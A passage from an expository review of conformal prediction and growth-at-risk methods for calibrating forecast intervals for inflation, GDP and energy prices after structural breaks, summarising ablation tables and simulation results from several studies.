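Oancea also removed the parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how much each removal worsened the interval score, along with the average gap between empirical and nominal coverage, which is 2.6 points for the full method.

| Part removed | Worsening of interval score, percent | Distance from nominal coverage, points |
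|---|---|---|
| Adaptive miss rate | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Scaling by expected error size | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Weight for recency | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Weight for general conditions | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Weight for regime | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Weight for similar inputs | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The adaptive miss rate improved coverage the most, and the rival adaptive methods also use one. Scaling the errors is a standard technique too, and could improve the simpler methods. Of the weights, only recency made much difference. The other three factors, which are more elaborate, together changed the score by less than 2 percent and barely changed coverage.

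Simulations gave similar results. In seven artificial settings, including a sudden break, gradual drift and switching regimes, Oancea's weighted method covered 90 to 91 percent of outcomes, but its average score rank was the worst, at 6.57 out of seven. After a sudden break in both level and volatility, the weighted method covered 90.4 percent of outcomes and adaptive conformal inference with one step size covered 90.0 percent, but the weighted method's score was 7 percent worse. It did not have the best score even in the setting it was designed for, which combined all the changes.

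Oancea suggests that the simulated changes were smooth and regular enough for an adaptive miss rate to track without weights. Real breaks may be less regular. The simulations also had 900 test periods, so an adaptive method had far longer to recover from its first misses than it would in 84 months of inflation data.

### Late feedback at longer horizons

An adaptive method can't use the result of a 12-month forecast until the year is over, so Oancea added each error to the record only once a real forecaster could have known it. The table shows the average coverage of the 90 percent intervals, in percent. Horizons are counted in each series' own periods, which are months for most series.

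| Periods ahead | Oancea's weighted method | FACI | SAOCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 86.8 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 6 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 80.4 |
| 12 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 78.6 |

The weighted method's advantage in coverage grew with the horizon, but its scores got worse. At 12 periods it had the worst average score rank of the seven methods, and split and rolling conformal prediction had the best. The scores leave out its unbounded intervals, which made up as many as 17 percent of its predictions for one series. Since an unbounded interval cannot miss, these intervals may also have raised its coverage.

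Recalibrating from misses is therefore weak protection against under-coverage in the year-ahead forecasts that central banks publish. If a surge begins just after a forecast, a bank can publish four quarterly forecasts before it knows the first year-ahead error. Errors at shorter horizons would show the problem sooner, as the Bank of England's one-quarter-ahead errors did in 2021.

### Revised data and the months of 2020

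Oancea used final vintages and expects somewhat weaker results in real time. Revisions should matter little for inflation, but they are large for US payrolls, retail sales and industrial production. An adaptive method would have to judge from the first release whether a forecast had missed, and a later revision could turn that miss into a hit after the interval had widened.

The test periods include 2020 for 40 of the 48 series: all 28 inflation series and the 12 monthly US series. The electricity data end at the beginning of 2015, and the daily financial tests start in 2022 or later. Oancea reports no separate results for 2020. The test for US unemployment covers 231 months, so missing every outcome from March to June 2020 would lower its coverage by only 1.7 percentage points. Average coverage could therefore be close to 90 percent even if the intervals missed every outcome in the first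 months of the pandemic.

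## Known break dates and too few crises: two limits of recalibration

Recalibration works only if the forecaster has past errors that resemble future ones. After a break, the forecaster has few new errors to use, and the old ones can mislead. A forecaster who knows the date of the break can at least discard the old errors. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, worked out how much this helps, using electricity market rule changes and interest-rate decisions whose dates were public in advance.

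Australia's electricity market switched to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. Li used errors from before the switch to set a 90 percent interval for the daily price in New South Wales, then left its width unchanged. The interval contained 206 of the next 400 daily prices, or 51.5 percent. Those 400 days also include the energy price surge of 2022, so the new rule may not be the main cause of the low coverage.

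### The next interval and the finished period

After a break, one forecaster may need the next interval to have a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome, while another may need 90 percent of the intervals over a whole period to contain their outcomes. These goals can conflict, because intervals that are too wide early in the period and too narrow later may still reach 90 percent overall.

Li sets the width of the next interval using only the errors since the break. If these n errors are independent, the interval's true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the difference takes four times as many errors. Li proves that no method, even one that uses the break date, can improve on this rate in the worst case. The table shows the average difference when the half-width follows the rank formula of split conformal prediction.

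| Errors since the break | Time needed with quarterly data, years | Average distance of true coverage from 90 percent, points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2¼ | 7.0 |
| 19 | 4¾ | 5.1 |
| 39 | 9¾ | 3.7 |
| 99 | 24¾ | 2.4 |

For the finished period, Li restarts adaptive conformal inference at the break. In this version, the half-width rises by 0.9g after a miss and falls by 0.1g after a hit, where g is the step size. Over M forecasts, it therefore changes by

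g × (number of misses − 0.1 × M).

If no error exceeds B, the half-width cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to B, so this total change is at most B + g. Dividing by gM gives

distance of the miss rate from 10 percent ≤ (B/g + 1)/M.

The possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, faster than 1/√n. But the formula limits only the total number of misses, so the width can still be wrong at any given moment. After a simulated two-standard-deviation shift in the mean, the next interval's coverage was still 6.5 points from nominal on average at the 5,000th forecast, because the width kept moving up and down in fixed steps.

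In the simulations, restarting the adaptive method was best at keeping the miss rate near 10 percent over the first 50 forecasts, and recomputing the width from new errors was best at giving an interval with accurate coverage at the 50th. After the two-standard-deviation shift, the adaptive method's miss rate over those 50 forecasts was on average 3.2 points away from 10 percent without a restart and 0.8 points away with one. Recomputing the width gave 4.9 points. After a larger, five-standard-deviation shift, the recomputed interval's coverage at the 50th forecast was on average 3.5 points from nominal, compared with 5.2 points for the best of five adaptive methods that did not use the break date.

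### Nine announced breaks

Li then examined nine real breaks, eight in power markets in Australia and the United States and one at the Federal Reserve's decision of 16 March 2022. Li measured the size of each break by how far the 90 percent quantile of the absolute errors moved, in standard deviations of the earlier errors. In simulations, restarting the adaptive method brought no gain for shifts up to 1.06 and a clear gain for shifts of 1.89 or more.

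Only the Australian settlement change, at 2.52, was large enough for a detectable gain. This finding comes from comparing the simulated gain with the smallest difference detectable in each data window, not from a measured improvement. The Australian data also show that a restart can achieve little when errors keep changing. At the 50th forecast, no method's interval was wide enough to contain more than 45 percent of the remaining 351 outcomes.

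For the Federal Reserve decision, Li forecast daily changes in the ten-year Treasury yield. An interval fixed before the decision covered 264 of the next 400 trading days, or 66 percent. Adaptive conformal inference came within 0.2 points of the nominal 90 percent over the same days, with or without a restart. Knowing the date helped more in setting the next interval. When Li recomputed the width from errors since the decision, coverage was 3.6 points from nominal on average, compared with 7.5 for the adaptive method. The comparison is based on a single break, and Li gives no margin of error.

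A separate test used 38 Federal Reserve decisions from April 2021 to December 2025 as possible break dates. A meeting calendar doesn't show how large a break will be, and most of these decisions barely changed the size of the errors. Discarding the record of past errors after each decision, about every six weeks, did more harm than good. Intervals recomputed after every decision covered 86.2 percent of outcomes, while adaptive conformal inference without restarts covered 90.0 percent.

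### From daily prices to quarterly GDP

Li's mathematical results apply to any series that meets their assumptions, but GDP provides far fewer observations than daily data. Matching 400 daily outcomes would take a century of quarterly data, and the 50th quarterly forecast after a break comes more than 12 years later. Year-ahead GDP forecasts also have overlapping errors, which violates the independence assumption behind the 1/√n formula.

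The pandemic was large enough to justify a restart, but its date was not known in advance. Lenza and Primiceri could date the start of the larger shocks in their model to March 2020 only because the collapse had already happened.

Even with a known break date, the forecaster has to wait for enough new errors. The rank formula needs at least 1/α − 1 of them to give a finite two-sided interval, or 9 for a 90 percent interval and 99 for a 99 percent one.

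Suppose a forecaster of quarterly GDP had discarded all errors through the first quarter of 2020. Every 90 percent interval would have been unbounded until the ninth new error arrived with the figure for the second quarter of 2022. The 99 percent intervals would remain unbounded until the figure for the last quarter of 2044 arrived.

Li interpolates between the ranked errors, which gives a finite interval as soon as two errors are available, but coverage is low at first. With two errors drawn from a uniform distribution, the expected coverage of a nominal 90 percent interval is 63 percent.

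### Growth-at-risk

Instead of waiting for new errors, a forecaster can let the interval depend on conditions already visible when the forecast is made. Growth-at-risk does this for the low quantiles of future GDP growth. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, found that these quantiles fall when financial conditions tighten, while the upper quantiles stay stable. The standard model for a given quantile is

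quantile of future growth = a + b × current growth + c × financial conditions.

Quantile regression estimates a, b and c separately for each quantile. For the 5 percent quantile, an outcome above the prediction adds 0.05 to the loss for each point of distance, and an outcome below it adds 0.95. The total loss is lowest when about one outcome in 20 falls below the prediction. Forecasters who want a full density then fit a skewed Student-t distribution to several of these quantiles.

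The method can react before any forecast has missed. According to *What Do Financial Conditions Tell Us about Risks to GDP Growth?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, tighter financial conditions widened the lower tail of the forecast for 2020 growth before weekly economic indicators weakened. Investors still had to recognise the pandemic first.

Very few observations determine a low quantile. US data from 1973 to 2016 cover about 175 quarters, so only about nine outcomes should lie below the 5 percent quantile. The United States had six recessions in that period, and quarters from the same recession are not independent evidence.

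A longer record includes more recessions, but the earlier ones come from a different economy. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Sasaki and Wang, 2025) uses US data back to 1893 to forecast growth a year ahead for 488 quarters. Only 27 outcomes fell outside the standard method's 90 percent band, when about 49 should have. The standard band stayed about as wide after 1945 as before, although growth had become much less volatile. The paper's own method lets the thickness of the tails depend on current conditions, and 48 outcomes fell outside its band. The data end in 2016, so the comparison excludes the pandemic.

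More recent data include the pandemic, but the sample is short. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, forecast US growth over four quarters for 70 dates from late 2008 to early 2026. Adding an index of financial conditions to a model with 123 other series reduced the forecast loss for the 5 to 25 percent quantiles by 16 percent. They estimate that these 70 overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as 20 independent observations.

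Twenty observations are far too few to check a 5 percent quantile. A test at the 5 percent level would reject correct calibration only if at least four outcomes fell below the quantile. If the true rate were 10 percent, the test would detect the error only about one time in eight.

### A conformal correction for low quantiles

Conformal prediction can also correct a single quantile. In *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk*, Bogani, Fontana and colleagues (2024) fit a model to half of the data and use the other half to check its predictions. To correct a 5 percent quantile, they subtract each outcome in the second half from its predicted quantile and take the 95 percent quantile of the differences. They then lower the next prediction by that amount.

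Suppose the model predicts a 5 percent quantile of −1.0, but 12 percent of outcomes in the second half fell below their predicted quantiles. If the 95 percent quantile of the differences (predicted quantile minus outcome) is 0.8, the corrected prediction is −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8. With exchangeable data, the chance of an outcome below the corrected quantile is at most 5 percent.

Here too, a finite 5 percent quantile with this guarantee needs at least 19 observations in the second half of the sample, and a 1 percent quantile needs at least 99. The smallest samples in Bogani and colleagues' simulations had 98 observations, which left 49 for the correction.

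They measured calibration by comparing each quantile's stated level with the share of outcomes that fell below that quantile, and averaged the absolute differences over 20 levels from 1 to 95 percent. In simulations with many predictors and 98 observations, the correction reduced this average difference from 8.0 to 1.2 percentage points for quantile regression. For quantile forests, which estimate quantiles from many decision trees, the correction reduced it from 1.9 to 1.3 points.

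The correction does not always help. In simulations without extra predictors but with extremely fat-tailed shocks, quantile regression had an average error of only 1.1 points at the same sample size, and the correction raised it to 1.5. Fitting the model to half of the data makes its estimates less accurate, which matters most when the original quantiles are already good.

Bogani and colleagues then applied the methods to US GDP growth from 1973 to 2016, using either an index of financial conditions or the main patterns in its roughly 100 components. The table shows the average calibration errors in percentage points.

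| Predictors and horizon | Quantile regression | Quantile regression, corrected | Quantile forest | Quantile forest, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, one quarter | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Index, one year | 17.7 | 11.5 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| Components, one quarter | 7.5 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Components, one year | 7.9 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The correction reduced the error in every row. But with the components as predictors, the uncorrected forest did nearly as well as the corrected one. Corrected quantile regression was better than both.

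Despite these gains, Bogani and colleagues saw no evidence that the guarantee held for actual GDP growth, because in many cases outcomes fell below the corrected quantiles more frequently than it allows. GDP growth depends on its own past, which violates exchangeability. The average over 20 levels is also a poor guide to the 5 percent quantile, which matters most for a crisis.

### Choosing which past errors to use

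If large errors are rare, a forecaster could deliberately include more of them when setting the interval width. *Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) tested this on forecasts of a monthly estimate of the probability of a US recession. Aadithiyan trained the models on 635 months before 2020, used adaptive conformal inference to set the interval widths from 254 of those months, and tested the intervals on 65 months.

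Six months ahead, nominal 90 percent intervals based on the most recent 254 months covered 40 of 59 outcomes (67.8 percent). Aadithiyan then used the 254 months with the most extreme errors, both large and small. Coverage rose to 48 of 59 (81.4 percent), but the average width tripled from 10.6 to 32.6 percentage points.

Much of this gain comes from widening the interval while still calling it a 90 percent interval. The largest 10 percent of the 254 selected errors are also the largest 4 percent of all 635 errors. Before any adaptive updates, the new "90 percent" interval therefore contains about 96 percent of the errors in the full record.

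The number of recession months affected coverage much less than the spread of the errors did. Across 200 random samples of 254 months, the distance between the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the errors explained 85 percent of the variation in six-month coverage, while the number of recession months explained 2 percent. Setting widths separately for recessions and expansions lowered coverage to 61.0 percent, even when the method was given the true state of the economy. Nearly all test months were expansions, and their intervals were now calculated without the large errors from recessions.

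Those results used errors from the models' training data, which tend to be too small. With errors from months outside the training data, coverage was 84.7 percent before the selection and 96.6 percent after it. Switching to these errors raised coverage by 17 points, more than the selection did with either set of errors. With so few forecasts, neither 84.7 nor 96.6 percent is clearly different from 90.

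The six-month test also did not include the crisis itself, because its outcomes begin after recession probability spiked in spring 2020. When Aadithiyan applied the same methods to a simpler model, coverage reached about 97 percent or more, but the intervals were at least 40 times as wide as the range of the outcomes.
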